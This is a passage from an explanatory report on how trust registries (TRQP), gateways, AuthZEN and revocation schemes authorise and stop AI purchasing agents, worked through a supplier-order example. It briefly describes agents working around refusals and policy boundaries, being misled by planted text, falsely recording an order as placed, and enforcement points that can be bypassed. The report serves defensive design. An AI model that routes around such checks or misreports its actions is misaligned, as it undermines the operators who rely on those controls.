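Alternatively, the registry could return the limit, and Supplier B could catch the $9,000 order itself by comparing the two. Affinidi's *Trust Registries & TRQP*, an explanatory page from a company that sells digital identity software, gives examples of replies with this kind of detail. One confirms that a bank's trading agent has authority to trade and includes the trader who authorised it, an expiry date and the condition that each trade stay below $1 million. Another, for a withdrawn agent, includes the reason for the revocation and the time it happened.

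| Information | ToIP's version 2.0 | Affinidi's examples | Kesselman's draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | Required | Included | Required |
| Time of evaluation | Required | Absent | Required |
| Who gave the permission | No field | Included | No field |
| Expiry | No field | Included for valid permissions | Optional |
| Conditions | No field | Included where they apply | No field |
| Time of revocation | No field | Included | No field |
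| Signature | No field | Absent | Required in the text, optional in the schema |

Affinidi's examples are not valid TRQP 2.0 messages, however. They use a different address and write `agent` where the standard has `entity_id`. They also leave out the required `authority_id`, so a registry that follows the standard should reject the query as incomplete. Affinidi nevertheless describes the format as the same across all trust registries. The documentation for Affinidi's own open-source registry uses the standard's addresses and field names, so a developer who learned the protocol from the explanatory page would have to rewrite the query to use that registry.

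A registry could add fields for expiry and conditions to a standard reply, since the schema doesn't forbid extra fields. But Supplier B's software might ignore a field it didn't recognise. If the registry returned `true` with a limit of $5,000, the software would then read only the `true`, and the $9,000 order would go through.

Even software that looks for conditions has to interpret them. Affinidi's examples write them as short phrases, such as "trades < $1M per transaction" and "requires-approval". Unless the two firms agree on a vocabulary, a person at Supplier B has to read each phrase and decide what it requires, which is slow when the buyer is an AI agent placing orders at night.

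The four required fields can express little. With one storage option, for example, the open-source registry files each record under the agent, authority, action and resource, so an amount in the query doesn't affect which record it finds. The documentation describes context as additional information for authorisation decisions, but doesn't explain how the software uses context sent with a query.

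### Signatures, logins and conformance

Version 2.0 does not require registries to sign their replies. HTTPS protects a reply on its way to Supplier B and establishes which server it came from. A month later, though, Supplier B has only the copy in its own log, and Firm A could claim that Supplier B altered it. A digital signature would settle that dispute. Kesselman's text requires a signature on every reply, but the accompanying schema makes it optional, so software that checks only the format would accept an unsigned reply. ToIP advises developers to verify replies with known keys and to guard against attackers resending old replies, but conformance does not require either.

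The standard also lets each operator decide who may query its registry. An operator can issue access tokens, require a certificate from each caller or let anyone ask. If Firm A's registry requires a login, Supplier B needs an account there, and perhaps at every other customer's registry too. Affinidi's open-source registry lets anyone read and list the stored records, but changing them requires a signed request from an administrator. Listing the records could show a competitor what Firm A's agents are allowed to buy.

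The sample query on Affinidi's explanatory page includes the action "execute-trades" and the ticker symbol of a particular share. This reveals a good deal about what the agent is doing, although Affinidi claims on the same page that a query reveals only that someone has verified the agent.

ToIP postponed delegation queries to a future version. If the purchasing agent passes part of an order to a second agent, Supplier B can ask whether Firm A has authorised the second agent directly, but not whether the first agent had the right to pass on its authority. *TRQL* proposes statements for delegation, but only between governing authorities, so it would need further work to cover two agents at Firm A.

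No test suite for version 2.0 existed when ToIP approved it, which ToIP acknowledges, and it intends to provide one. Affinidi's statement that its registry is "fully compliant" is therefore its own assessment. Ayra is developing tests for its network that could show whether members' systems work with one another. For a supplier outside the network, the best check is probably a few trial queries.

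### Asking about a past date

In November an auditor may want to know whether Firm A permitted Friday's order when it arrived. The auditor can send the same query with `time` in the context set to 9:05 on 2 October. ToIP defines `time` as the date and time for which the statement has to be valid. If a query omits it, the registry uses the current time on its own clock. Supplier B should omit `time` when checking a live order, because if Supplier B's clock is slow, the query could refer to a moment before Firm A withdrew the permission.

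A registry can answer queries about the past only if it has kept its old records. The 2024 draft required a registry that held only current data to return an error, and no data, when a query specified another date. Version 2.0 still requires registries to interpret the time as given, but it no longer specifies an error for those that can't. A badly built registry might return November's permissions instead, and the auditor couldn't tell from the reply.

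One of the standard's own examples adds to the confusion by swapping two time fields. According to the schema, `time_evaluated` is when the registry ran the query, and `time_requested` is the time the query is about. In the sample reply, `time_evaluated` contains the date from the query, and `time_requested` contains a date several days later. Two developers could reasonably build registries that use the fields in opposite ways.

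Corrections to the records cause a subtler problem, because they can change the registry's answer about a past date. Suppose Firm A withdrew the permission on Thursday, but nobody recorded this until the following Monday, with Thursday as the effective date. On Friday the registry returned `true`, and Supplier B shipped the bearings in good faith. In November, a query about Friday returns `false`. Both replies match the records at the time of each query, but the later one makes Supplier B look careless.

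Supplier B should therefore save the reply it receives on Friday, because a later query can't recover it. The `time` parameter lets an auditor see what Firm A's records now show about Friday. To learn what Supplier B knew when it shipped the goods, the auditor needs the original reply, preferably signed.

### Versions and use so far

The task force published its first registry protocol in September 2021. Version 2.0 went through two public reviews, in April and May 2025 and from December 2025 to January 2026, according to a ToIP steering committee member in UNICC's *What role might the Trust Registry Query Protocol (TRQP) have in GRID*. For the second review, the editors replaced two older fields with the current ones, which separate the action from the resource. ToIP had approved version 2.0 by late April 2026. A working draft of the next version exists, but 2.0 appears to be the latest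 approved one.

These changes matter to buyers of registry software because a product that claims to support TRQP may support an older version. Kesselman's draft combines the action and the resource in a single authorisation identifier and puts the query in the web address. A registry built to that draft could not process Supplier B's query. Ayra's slides from November 2025 already use the four fields of version 2.0.

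There is little evidence of live use. Ayra claims in its slides that the technology works at scale but gives no figures. It announces a demonstration for members on 25 November 2025, with proofs of concept and pilot projects to follow. Anyone can use Affinidi's software to run a registry, which shows that a developer can implement the protocol but not that trading partners rely on it. The steering committee member only suggests discussing whether GRID, a United Nations directory of registrars, could answer TRQP queries.

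Most of this work concerns credentials such as driving licences and business cards. ToIP's announcement of the second review, for example, uses a Californian driving licence to explain why TRQP is needed. The authority to issue such a licence rarely changes and does not depend on an amount of money. An agent's permission to spend money can change from one day to the next and often has a limit, so success with licences would be only weak evidence that the protocol works for purchasing agents.

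## How an answer becomes a refusal

On Friday the registry returns `false`, but the bearings can still leave the warehouse because the reply is only data on Supplier B's server. Supplier B needs an enforcement point that reads the reply and blocks the order, and someone has to install it and keep it connected.

### Affinidi's Trust Check

Affinidi sells a gateway, which is software that carries messages between a company's own agents and outside agents. Suppose Supplier B takes orders through its own agent and puts this gateway in front of it. Affinidi's *Agent validation via a trust registry* explains that an administrator can add a Trust Check, which queries a registry about each agent that sends a request. The Trust Check only reports its results. Even if the check fails, the order continues to Supplier B's agent unless the administrator has also added a policy that refuses it.

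Affinidi supplies a short policy for this in Rego, a language for writing access rules. Without its header line, and with comments added, it reads:

```rego
default allow = false      # refuse unless the rule below holds

allow if {
    # at least one check ran
    count(input.trust_check_results.caller) > 0
    # and every check that ran was passed
    every r in input.trust_check_results.caller { r.ok }
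}
```

The `count` line is needed because a statement about every member of an empty list is automatically true. If no Trust Check ran, the `every` line would still hold, and without the `count` line the order would go through unchecked.

Routine maintenance can leave one of the gateway's exits to outside agents without checks. Since version 1.0.2, each exit runs only its own Trust Checks. If an older check covered all exits, the upgrade gives each exit a copy, which an administrator then keeps or removes. If the administrator removes a copy and the policy looks only for failed results, the gateway lets everything through that exit.

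The administrator also has to choose the right query. In Affinidi's gateway, a "Recognition" query with its optional fields left blank checks whether the authority owns the agent. Firm A still owns its agent on Friday, so the order would pass. Supplier B needs an "Authorization" query about placing orders for machine parts.

Affinidi recommends two tests. A request from an agent that the registry recognises should return code 200, and a request from an unknown agent should return 403, the code for a forbidden request. A developer might run only the first test, which would succeed even with no policy in place.

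### The reference monitor and complete mediation

*Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) set out a research plan for the US Air Force, which wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. The study popularised the reference monitor, a mechanism that checks a program's attempts to reach data and blocks the unauthorised ones. It must check every attempt, resist tampering, and be small enough to analyse and test thoroughly.

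A Trust Check blocks nothing without a policy, and the policy applies only to the route where the administrator attaches it.

Anderson was sceptical of testing a system by attacking it. Every known team of hired attackers had broken into its target, and he argued that a failed attack would not have shown whether the system was secure. Similarly, Affinidi's 403 test can show that one route refuses one unknown agent, but not whether other routes would.

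In 1975 the computer scientists Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder set out the principle of complete mediation, which requires a system to check that every access to every object is authorized. The checks must continue while the system starts up, recovers from a crash, shuts down or undergoes maintenance. The system also needs a foolproof way to identify the source of each request. Designers should be wary of reusing an earlier result to save time, because the authority behind it may have changed.

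Suppose Supplier B's ordering system crashes on Friday morning, and a recovery program reloads the waiting orders straight into the warehouse queue. The order then gets past a check that normally works.

Saltzer and Schroeder also recommended refusing by default, as Affinidi's policy does. A mistake in a rule that grants permission tends to block legitimate requests, and people soon complain, whereas a mistake in a rule that lists forbidden requests tends to let something through, which may go unnoticed.

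AI agents make an unguarded route more dangerous. A conventional purchasing program uses the routes its programmer gave it, but an agent may try another route after a refusal because its task is unfinished. In an announcement by the OpenID Foundation (2026), a standards body, Nick Davis of Okta claims that agents now work around policy boundaries in increasingly complex ways. He gives no data, and Okta has a commercial interest in the problem because it sells identity and access software.

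### Three places for the enforcement point

| Enforcement point | What it has to trust | What never passes it |
|---|---|---|
| A hook in Firm A's harness | That the harness calls the hook before every tool call | Actions that do not use a tool call |
| A gateway between the firms | That orders have no other route, and that the agent's identity is genuine | Orders by phone or website, and the agent's work inside Firm A |
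| Supplier B's ordering system | Its own login check, the registry's reply and every piece of its own code that can create an order | Anything the agent does elsewhere |

A hook is a function that runs before each tool call. It can examine the whole request before anything leaves Firm A, and it still runs if planted text misleads the model. Uchibeke acknowledges that an attacker who controls the harness can bypass the hook, and that no analysis of the decision algorithm can prove that the harness calls it.

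A permitted tool call can also start another program, and the hook can't monitor what that program does next. Uchibeke cites a warning about this from the chip maker Nvidia, which recommends running agents in isolated virtual machines. A more basic drawback is that Supplier B can't tell from outside whether Firm A has installed a hook.

With a gateway, one check can cover agents built on many frameworks. But if the purchasing agent can also control a web browser, it could log in to Supplier B's website and order there without going through the gateway.

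Calls to tools can go unchecked even when all the software conforms to a standard. *AuthZen Profile for Model Context Protocol Tool Authorization* (Tulshibagwale and Olivier, 2026) proposes that each tool's description include instructions for checking calls to it. Tulshibagwale and Olivier warn that if no enforcement point on the route reads those instructions, the call is subject only to older controls, such as the broad permissions attached to a login.

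Tulshibagwale and Olivier let the agent's software query the decision point before it calls a tool. The server that offers the tool may still run its own check, since its operator may have no reason to trust the agent's software. Tulshibagwale and Olivier describe checking at both the gateway and the server as redundant, which is true as long as no call can bypass the gateway.

More elaborate designs also depend on interception. *Verifiable Agentic Infrastructure* (He and Yu, 2026) proposes that several independent evaluators approve each high-stakes action, but it assumes that the underlying system already intercepts every action.

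Supplier B should therefore put its main check in the ordering system, because no order exists until that system records it. Firm A still needs its own hook, because Supplier B's check would not stop the agent from sending Firm A's stock records to another company.

### The Open Agent Passport algorithm

Uchibeke's system, the Open Agent Passport (OAP), runs at the hook. A passport is a signed credential that lists an agent's capabilities and limits. A separate "policy pack" contains the rules for one type of action. The decision doesn't use a language model, so the same inputs always give the same result.

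Suppose the purchasing agent's passport lists a capability for placing orders and a limit of $5,000 an order. Monday's tool call, for $4,600 of bearings, would go through these steps:

1. **Status.** The passport must be active. Firm A has not suspended it, so the check continues.
2. **Capability.** The passport must list the type of action requested. It lists placing orders.
3. **Policy.** The software looks up the policy pack for that capability and refuses the call if none exists. Firm A has one.
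4. **Assurance level.** Each pack sets a minimum for how thoroughly someone has verified the agent's identity, on a scale that runs from a bare claim to checks of financial records. Firm A's pack requires a verified GitHub account, and Firm A has gone one level further by proving control of its internet domain.
5. **Limits.** Each rule in the pack describes a reason to refuse, such as `amount > limits.max_per_tx`. Since 4,600 is less than 5,000, this rule doesn't apply.
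6. **Approval.** If the passport requires a person's approval, the result is "escalate". Firm A's does not, so the result is "allow".

Tuesday's order for $5,750 fails at step 5 with the code `oap.limit_exceeded`, which the harness can turn into an explanation for the user. Friday's order fails at step 1 if someone at Firm A suspended the passport on Thursday. Otherwise, the algorithm allows it. In Uchibeke's own tests, rules of this kind blocked transfers that attackers had got the model to request.

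In the algorithm as Uchibeke prints it, the approval step checks a single yes-or-no setting in the passport and ignores the amount. Firm A could require approval for every order or for none, but it could not use this setting to send only orders above $4,000 to a manager. The reference software doesn't implement the step yet, so companies that need approvals have to build them separately.

OAP version 1.0 also checks each call separately. Wednesday's $9,000 order for 100 shaft couplings fails, but two orders for 50 couplings at $4,500 each pass. The sample passport sets a daily limit of $25,000, but a rule that checks one call at a time can't add up the day's orders. Uchibeke acknowledges this weakness, and a draft of version 1.1 keeps running totals.

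Firm A may also have to write its own rules. Uchibeke lists 21 published policy packs, five of them for financial operations such as refunds and payouts. None is specifically for purchase orders, although one covers general transactions.

### Adding a local rule on amounts

Firm A's registry confirms only that the agent may order machine parts. The $5,000 limit is in the contract between the two firms, so Supplier B can likewise add its own rule refusing any order from this agent above $5,000. It would then ship only orders that pass both the registry check and this rule.

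| Order | Registry's reply | Within $5,000? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday, $4,600 | `true` | Yes | Ship |
| Tuesday, $5,750 | `true` | No | Refuse |
| Wednesday, $9,000 | `true` | No | Refuse |
| Friday, $4,600 | `false` | Yes | Refuse |

Supplier B would have shipped Tuesday's and Wednesday's orders without the local rule, and Friday's without the registry. In a policy like Affinidi's, the limit would be a third condition in the `allow` rule, provided the gateway passes the order's amount to the policy.

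The drawback is that Supplier B's copy of Firm A's limit can go out of date. If Firm A lowers the limit to $3,000 but updates only its own systems, Supplier B will continue to accept orders of $4,600. The contract should therefore specify who has to report a change and how quickly.

### AuthZEN, an interface for asking the decision point

Supplier B's ordering system could apply both tests itself, but a company with several order channels would then have to maintain the rules in each of them. A separate decision point solves this if every channel can query it in the same way. Gazitt, Brossard and Tulshibagwale, in *Authorization API 1.0*, define a common format for such queries. The standard comes from AuthZEN, a working group of the OpenID Foundation. For Wednesday's order, the enforcement point could send:

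```json
{
  "subject": { "type": "agent", "id": "purchasing-agent-7" },
  "action": {
    "name": "place-order",
    "properties": { "amount_usd": 9000 }
  },
  "resource": { "type": "part", "id": "shaft-coupling" }
}
```

The decision point then queries Firm A's registry, applies the $5,000 rule and returns `{"decision": false}`. AuthZEN covers the exchange inside Supplier B, and TRQP covers the query to Firm A. AuthZEN does not specify how the decision point reaches its result, so Supplier B still has to write the rule that uses the amount.

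If the decision is `false`, the request must not go ahead. A `true` decision can come with further information, and an enforcement point that doesn't understand that information may reject the decision. Supplier B's software may therefore stop when it receives a condition it can't interpret, but the standard doesn't require it to.

Authorization API 1.0 is a final specification, so it will not be revised further. The OpenID Foundation's *Authorization API 1.0 Final Specification Approved* (2026) reports 81 votes for, 1 against and 25 abstentions. The additions for AI agents are still drafts.

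One of these is Tulshibagwale and Olivier's profile, COAZ, for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that agents use to find and call tools. COAZ adds a mapping to a tool's description, which the enforcement point uses to turn a call into an AuthZEN query. In one example, the mapping labels a transfer of more than 10,000 as highly sensitive, so the decision point can apply a stricter rule to it. In another, a tool can copy a file only if the decision point allows it both to read the original and to write the copy.

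Under COAZ, the enforcement point must not run the tool if the decision is no, if it can't build the query, or if it can't reach the decision point. The weather tool example in the February 2026 draft leaves out the `context` field that the draft requires, so an enforcement point that followed the text strictly would refuse to run that tool. COAZ became an official working group draft in June 2026, according to the OpenID Foundation. It is optional, and existing MCP software that doesn't support it ignores the extra fields.

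*AuthZEN Access Request and Approval Profile* (McGuinness, 2026) covers decisions that need a person's approval first. Suppose Firm A requires a manager to confirm orders above $4,000. The decision point first returns `false` for Monday's order, with a note that the agent may request approval. The enforcement point files the request, and the manager approves it. The enforcement point then queries the decision point again, and the order proceeds only if the second answer is `true`.

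The second query matters because an approval can take days. If the manager doesn't approve Monday's request until Friday, Firm A will already have withdrawn the agent's permission, and the second query will return `false`. A simpler system that treated the manager's approval as permission to order would still allow the bearings order.

AuthZEN doesn't determine whose permission counts. The Decentralized Identity Foundation's *Delegated Authority Evaluations v1.0 Preview* notes that the authority an enforcement point consults is still at the decision server. If Supplier B queried a decision point run by a stranger, it would receive a well-formed `true` or `false` without learning whether Firm A backed that answer. Supplier B still needs a registry or a contract to establish that.

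### What can change between decision and execution

A decision applies to an order as it stood when the decision point examined it. Suppose Supplier B checks Monday's order at $11.50 a bearing, and the price rises to $12.75 before the system records the order. The 400 bearings now cost $5,100, but the `true` the system received was for an order of $4,600. Programmers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use problem.

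Binding the decision to the exact order prevents this. The decision point computes a hash of the order, a short string that changes if anything in the order changes, and includes it in the signed decision. Just before recording the order, the enforcement point computes the hash again and refuses the order if the two hashes differ. Each decision should also work only once, or the agent could submit the same approved order twice.

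*An Enforcement-Point Profile for Authorization Receipts* (Schrock, 2026) proposes a format that binds the query and the reply to the exact action under review. The draft is an individual submission to the internet's main standards body, which accepts drafts from anyone, so it has no official standing. AuthZEN's basic reply contains only `true` or `false`, so Supplier B would have to add the hash itself.

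An order that passes through several of Supplier B's systems can change at more points. For instance, the ordering system may approve 400 bearings, and the warehouse system may then round the quantity up to a full pallet. Olivier, a co-chair of the AuthZEN group, suggests passing the decision from one service to the next with Transaction Tokens, another draft standard. The warehouse system would still have to check the quantity against the token before packing.

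Even if the order stays the same, the facts behind it can change. *When AI Agents Commit* (He and Yu, 2026) describes a supply-chain agent that checks the stock, a vendor's certificate, the spending policy and a manager's approval before it submits an order. While the model is still working, another order may change the stock. The issuer may revoke the certificate, which a hash would miss because the file is unchanged. The manager may withdraw the approval while the agent's database login still works. The agent may also record the order as placed when the database has rejected it, and plan its next steps from that false record.

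He and Yu's system records every fact the agent received and seals the list together with the proposed order. When the order is ready to be saved to the database, the system locks those facts so they can't change until the save is complete. In strict mode, the order goes through only if every fact is still as the agent saw it. A looser mode accepts changed facts if the order still satisfies the current rules. Firm A might prefer the looser mode for bearings, since a small change in stock rarely makes an order wrong.

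The prototype designed by He and Yu stopped every fault they introduced and added an average of 3.22 milliseconds to each database write. They also designed the 28 test scenarios, so the result mainly shows that the mechanism can work under the conditions they had in mind. The mechanism works only if every program that changes the facts respects the locks.

Supplier B can briefly lock its own price list, but it can't lock Firm A's staff records. It would need Firm A's registry to guarantee that its answer will stay valid until Supplier B has recorded the order, and TRQP has no way to provide that guarantee.

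In *Verifiable Agentic Infrastructure*, He and Yu limit the damage instead. Each approval gives the agent authority for one action on one resource within a set time, and can require another check at execution. In their example, an agent proposes to shut down a cloud server that seems unused, and the system checks the server's traffic again just before the shutdown. Supplier B could likewise query Firm A's registry immediately before recording the order, but if Firm A withdraws the permission a second after the reply, the order still goes through.

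## How long a revoked permission keeps working

A one-second gap between the registry's reply and the recorded order is close to the best case. Supplier B may be relying on a reply it saved minutes ago, and Firm A's decision to withdraw the permission may take hours to reach the registry. The staleness window is the whole time a supplier can still accept an authorisation after the authority has withdrawn it. Here, it runs from Firm A's decision until Supplier B's system can no longer record an order on the old permission.

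### What "real time" covers

Affinidi describes registry answers as real-time and revocation as instant. Microsoft's *Continuous access evaluation* gives more exact times for a service that cuts off a person's access to email and files when, for example, an administrator disables their account. Microsoft calls the response "near real time" but warns that it can take up to 15 minutes. A change to someone's group membership can take up to a day to apply.

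To be testable, a claim of real-time revocation has to name a starting event, an end event and the longest delay between them. Affinidi's claim starts when Firm A's software calls the revoke function and ends at the next query to the registry. Delays before and after that also keep the permission alive, as this example for Thursday afternoon shows:

| Delay | What happens | Length |
|---|---|---|
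| Recording | A manager ends the arrangement at 4:00, and a clerk enters the change at 4:45 | 45 minutes |
| Publication | The registry copies Firm A's database on the hour, at 5:00 | 15 minutes |
| Saved reply | Supplier B received a `true` just before 5:00 and reuses it until 5:05 | 5 minutes |
| Work under way | An order that passed the check at 5:05 waits in a queue until 5:15 | 10 minutes |

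The permission kept working for 75 minutes, although revocation at the registry was instant. If the clerk had waited until Monday to enter the change, the recording delay would have been much longer than the others. No query protocol can shorten that delay, but Firm A could by linking its staff database to its purchasing permissions.

Authority can become outdated as the work progresses without anyone withdrawing it, for instance because the task is finished or the user has changed the instructions. Surapani and colleagues call this "authorization decay". The agent's login may remain valid, and the registry will return `true` until someone notices the change.

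### What a five-minute cache lets through

A cache stores earlier replies so that software can reuse them instead of asking again. Affinidi's sample code keeps replies for 300 seconds, and Affinidi concedes that a saved reply may be out of date if the permission is revoked during that time. Suppose the agent makes 60 calls a minute, the limit in Uchibeke's sample permit. If the registry records the revocation just after Supplier B saves a `true`, the agent can still make 300 calls, or 60 a minute for five minutes. If the revocation comes at a random moment in those five minutes, the agent can still make 150 calls on average.

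If each of the 300 calls were an order for $4,600, the orders would total $1.38 million. The same permit's $25,000 daily limit would stop the agent after five orders, provided someone kept a running total.

The longer delays that Microsoft reports would let through many more calls at the same rate:

| Delay | Where the figure comes from | Calls at 60 a minute |
|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | Affinidi's sample cache | 300 |
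| 15 minutes | Microsoft's upper figure for a disabled account | 900 |
| 1 hour | Microsoft's default life for an access token | 3,600 |
| 1 day | Microsoft's upper figure for a group change | 86,400 |

Affinidi's sample code also stores each saved reply under the agent's identifier alone. If Supplier B had asked whether the agent may read the catalogue and received `true`, the code could reuse that reply when the agent tries to place an order. A safe cache stores each reply under all the fields of the query.

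Version 2.0 of TRQP has no field for how long a supplier may reuse a reply. A draft set of additional requirements, *TRQP Security & Privacy Profile (TSPP) v0.5.0*, would make every registry include an expiry time and every client respect it.

A saved refusal can also be out of date. If Firm A restores the permission, Supplier B may keep rejecting valid orders until the cache expires. Microsoft reports a similar lag when an administrator re-enables an account, typically 15 minutes for some services and 35 to 40 for email.

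### Limiting calls instead of minutes

Parakhin (2026), in *The Bureaucracy of Speed*, gives a general upper limit on the number of unauthorised calls, which is the call rate multiplied by the time a permission stays valid. A faster agent can therefore do more damage in the same time. Parakhin proposes credentials that expire after a fixed number of calls. With a limit of 50, a revoked agent can make at most 50 more calls, however fast it works.

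Parakhin compared four methods in a simulation of a sales agent that makes 100 calls per time step:

| Method | Setting | Unauthorised calls |
|---|---|---|
| Credential with a time limit | 60 steps | 6,000 |
| Periodic check | Every 23 steps | 2,400 |
| Message pushed to the agent | 5 steps to arrive | 500 |
| Credential with a call limit | 50 calls | 50 |

The simulated agent works at a constant rate, so these figures match the formulas exactly and confirm little beyond the arithmetic. In a simulated bank with slower agents, the averages ranged only from 14.9 to 35.3, and the call limit did slightly worse than the time limit. Parakhin works at Okta, which sells identity software.

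A 50-call limit still allows $230,000 in purchases at $4,600 per order, and Parakhin acknowledges that an attacker could choose the most damaging calls. An agent that places two orders a day could also go unchecked for 25 days, so a credential for ordering needs a time limit as well.

### Orders already under way

Suppose the agent sets up a repeat order on Wednesday for 400 bearings every Friday. Firm A disables the agent's login on Thursday. Supplier B's scheduler still creates the order on Friday, because the instruction is already in Supplier B's database and running it doesn't require a login.

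*Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) explains why the usual signs that an agent has stopped don't prove that it has. A confirmed cancellation shows only that the other system accepted or attempted it. Revoking a token disables it, but jobs already in a queue can still run, and other credentials derived from the token can still work.

Zhu and Wang tested what happened to an action scheduled before its permission was withdrawn. The action still went through in two runs that relied on cancellation, and in a third where the authority had also stopped issuing new permissions. It was blocked in both runs that added a barrier at the system carrying it out. The test suite was small and of their own design, but it shows that the barrier has to be at that system. Supplier B needs to repeat its check when the scheduler creates each order.

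In a related experiment, Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, had AI coding agents prepare software for release, then revoked the agents' approval before publication. A publishing service that checked only whether the software and its destination had changed still published all 12 revoked releases, while a service that also checked the approval at the moment of publication published none.

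Santos-Grueiro proposes a reservation for cases where one party controls the approval and another carries out the action, as with Firm A and Supplier B. A reservation permits one exact action, works only once and expires soon. Firm A could issue one for Monday's 400 bearings, and Supplier B's system would use it up in the same step that records the order. If Firm A then withdrew permission too late, at most one order could go through. TRQP has no message for such a reservation, so the two firms would have to build it themselves.

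*Faramesh* (2026), a design for controlling agents' actions, takes a simpler approach in which each permit can have a validity period, and an action that runs after that period needs a new decision. Revoking a permit blocks later attempts but does not undo completed actions.

Zhou and Zhang note that revoking access can't recall information that a recipient already has. If the agent sent Firm A's stock records to Supplier B on Wednesday, withdrawing its permission on Thursday doesn't get them back. Bearings are easier to recover, because Supplier B may agree to a return.

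### The cost of asking every time

Supplier B could avoid stale caches by querying the registry before every call. The median authorisation check in Uchibeke's benchmarks took 53 milliseconds, which would add about 10.6 seconds to a task with 200 calls. Uchibeke says a typical tool takes between 200 milliseconds and several seconds to run, so the check would lengthen a typical call by about a quarter at most.

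That estimate is favourable because it measures only Uchibeke's own server and leaves out the time a query spends crossing the network. It also uses the median in place of the average, although a few very slow replies can add a lot to the total while barely moving the median. Web browsers' online checks in 2012 took about 300 milliseconds at the median and nearly a second on average, according to ImperialViolet (2012), the blog of the Google engineer Adam Langley. At that average, 200 checks would take about three minutes.

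But most of the agent's calls don't commit Firm A to anything. If five of the 200 place orders and the rest search catalogues, Supplier B can use saved replies for the searches and query the registry for the orders. Five checks at 53 milliseconds each take about a quarter of a second, which is a short delay to protect orders worth up to $5,000 each.

Reduced reliability is the more serious drawback. A registry that is available 99.9% of the time is down for about 43 minutes every 30 days. If Supplier B also has to query its trade association's registry, and that registry has the same availability but fails independently, Supplier B will lack at least one answer for about 86 minutes over the same period.

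### When the registry does not answer

If Supplier B can't complete the check, its system must either refuse the order (failing closed) or let it through (failing open).

If Supplier B rejects orders when it can't reach the registry (failing closed), Firm A's production line can stop for lack of bearings and Supplier B may lose the sale, even though nobody has done anything wrong. Accepting the orders unchecked (failing open) avoids this, but one of the two firms must then pay for any order that Firm A had forbidden. Failing open also gives an attacker with a stolen login a reason to overload the registry, because Supplier B would then accept the attacker's orders.

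Uchibeke's system fails closed by default. An operator can set it to fail open during development or a migration, and the audit log records that choice. The TSPP draft requires software that queries a registry to handle "indeterminate" as a third outcome, alongside true and false. Supplier B still has to decide what to do with the order when the result is indeterminate.

Too many interruptions can also weaken the check. Surapani and colleagues warn that people who have to reauthorise an agent too often grow tired of it and grant broad, lasting approvals. If a registry fails closed several times a week, Supplier B's staff might likewise add a permanent exception for a good customer.

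### Web certificates and the unanswered query

A website's certificate can still be genuine and unexpired after its issuer revokes it. Issuers originally published lists of revoked certificates for browsers to download. The Online Certificate Status Protocol (OCSP) let a browser look up a single certificate instead, much as TRQP lets Supplier B look up a single agent.

Browsers often got no reply when they sent an OCSP query to check whether a certificate had been revoked. heise online's *Schedule published* describes the servers that answered these queries as notoriously overloaded and unstable. Langley also writes in ImperialViolet (2014) that a hotel's Wi-Fi login page often needs a certificate, but the network blocks the browser's query about it until the guest has logged in. Browsers therefore accepted certificates when they got no reply.

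Competition also discouraged browsers from being strict. Dark Reading's *Solving The SSL Certificate-Revocation Checking Shortfall* reports a fear that if one browser refused to open sites when it couldn't complete a revocation check, its users would switch to a more lenient one. The strict browser would have lost users because of outages on servers it didn't run.

Langley's 2012 post compares a check that fails open to "a seat-belt that snaps when you crash", because an attacker who can intercept a user's connection to a website can usually block the status query too. Google turned these checks off in Chrome that year.

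In *Certificate lifetimes*, Markham (2017) of Mozilla quotes Kirk Hall's opposing argument that even if 10% of queries went unanswered, warning users in the other 90% of cases would greatly improve their security. Markham answers with Langley's point about attackers.

Which of them is right for Supplier B depends on what caused the bad order. An agent that someone forgot to switch off doesn't interfere with the registry, so a check that fails open would catch its orders almost every time. Langley's objection holds if the order came from a thief who can take the registry offline.

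Engineers also tried stapling, in which the website fetches a recent signed status reply and presents it with the certificate. A stricter version, Must-Staple, required browsers to reject the certificate if the reply was missing. Helme explains in *Let's Encrypt to end OCSP support in 2025* that Must-Staple never became popular because it made a site's availability depend on a server outside its owner's control.

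*OCSP Service Has Reached End of Life* (Aas, 2025) announced that Let's Encrypt, a large non-profit certificate authority, had switched off its OCSP service on 6 August 2025. At its peak that year, the service received about 340 billion requests a month, or more than 140,000 a second. A delivery network handled most of these, leaving 15,000 a second for Let's Encrypt's own servers. Aas gives privacy as the main reason for closing the service, followed by the resources needed to run it.

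Let's Encrypt now publishes revocations only as lists. Browser makers can collect such lists and send compact versions to their users, so browsers don't have to send a query about each site. Shutting down the query service was easier because the certificates were short-lived. Let's Encrypt stopped putting the service's address in new certificates on 7 May, and by August every certificate that contained it had expired.

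The maximum lifetime of a public website's certificate fell to 200 days in March 2026 and is due to fall to 47 in March 2029. Let's Encrypt issued its first six-day certificate in February 2025. Even six days is too long for an agent's credential, which should last minutes rather than days, because an agent making 60 calls a minute could make 518,400 in that time.

### Payment cards and stand-in decisions

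In the early 1970s, a shop assistant checked a customer's card against a printed bulletin of lost, stolen and cancelled cards. For purchases above a set amount, called the floor limit, the shop also telephoned for approval. A card stolen after the bulletin went to press could therefore keep working for days for small purchases. In 1973, the network that later became Visa introduced a computer system for approvals, which cut the typical wait from several minutes to less than one.

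If the bank that issued a card doesn't reply to a query in time, the card network can decide in its place, which is known as stand-in processing. The network follows limits the bank set in advance, such as a maximum amount or number of purchases. The bank normally has to honour a purchase the network approved within those limits.

The bank therefore chooses how much risk to accept during an outage and pays if it chooses badly. It also runs the system that failed, so it has a reason to make that system reliable. Browser makers had no comparable arrangement with the organisations that ran OCSP servers.

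Firm A and Supplier B could write a similar rule into their contract. While Firm A's registry is unreachable, Supplier B might accept up to three orders a day of no more than $500 each, and Firm A would pay for them even if it had withdrawn the permission. Firm A could then lose at most $1,500 a day. Small, urgent orders for parts could still go through, while a $4,600 order for bearings would wait.

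### Shorter credentials, lists and pushed events

Firm A could give its agent a credential that lasts five minutes and stop renewing it when the permission ends. Supplier B then doesn't have to query a registry about each order. But the agent needs 288 credentials a day, and if the server that issues them is down for longer than five minutes, the agent has to stop. Microsoft experimented with shorter token lifetimes and found that they made its services less reliable and less pleasant to use without eliminating the risk.

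Firm A could instead publish a list of withdrawn permissions. If it updates the list every hour and Supplier B downloads it every hour, a withdrawal can take up to two hours to reach Supplier B's system, because Firm A may withdraw the permission just after one update and Supplier B may download the list just before the next. Supplier B can still check the list if Firm A's server is briefly down, since it has the last copy it downloaded.

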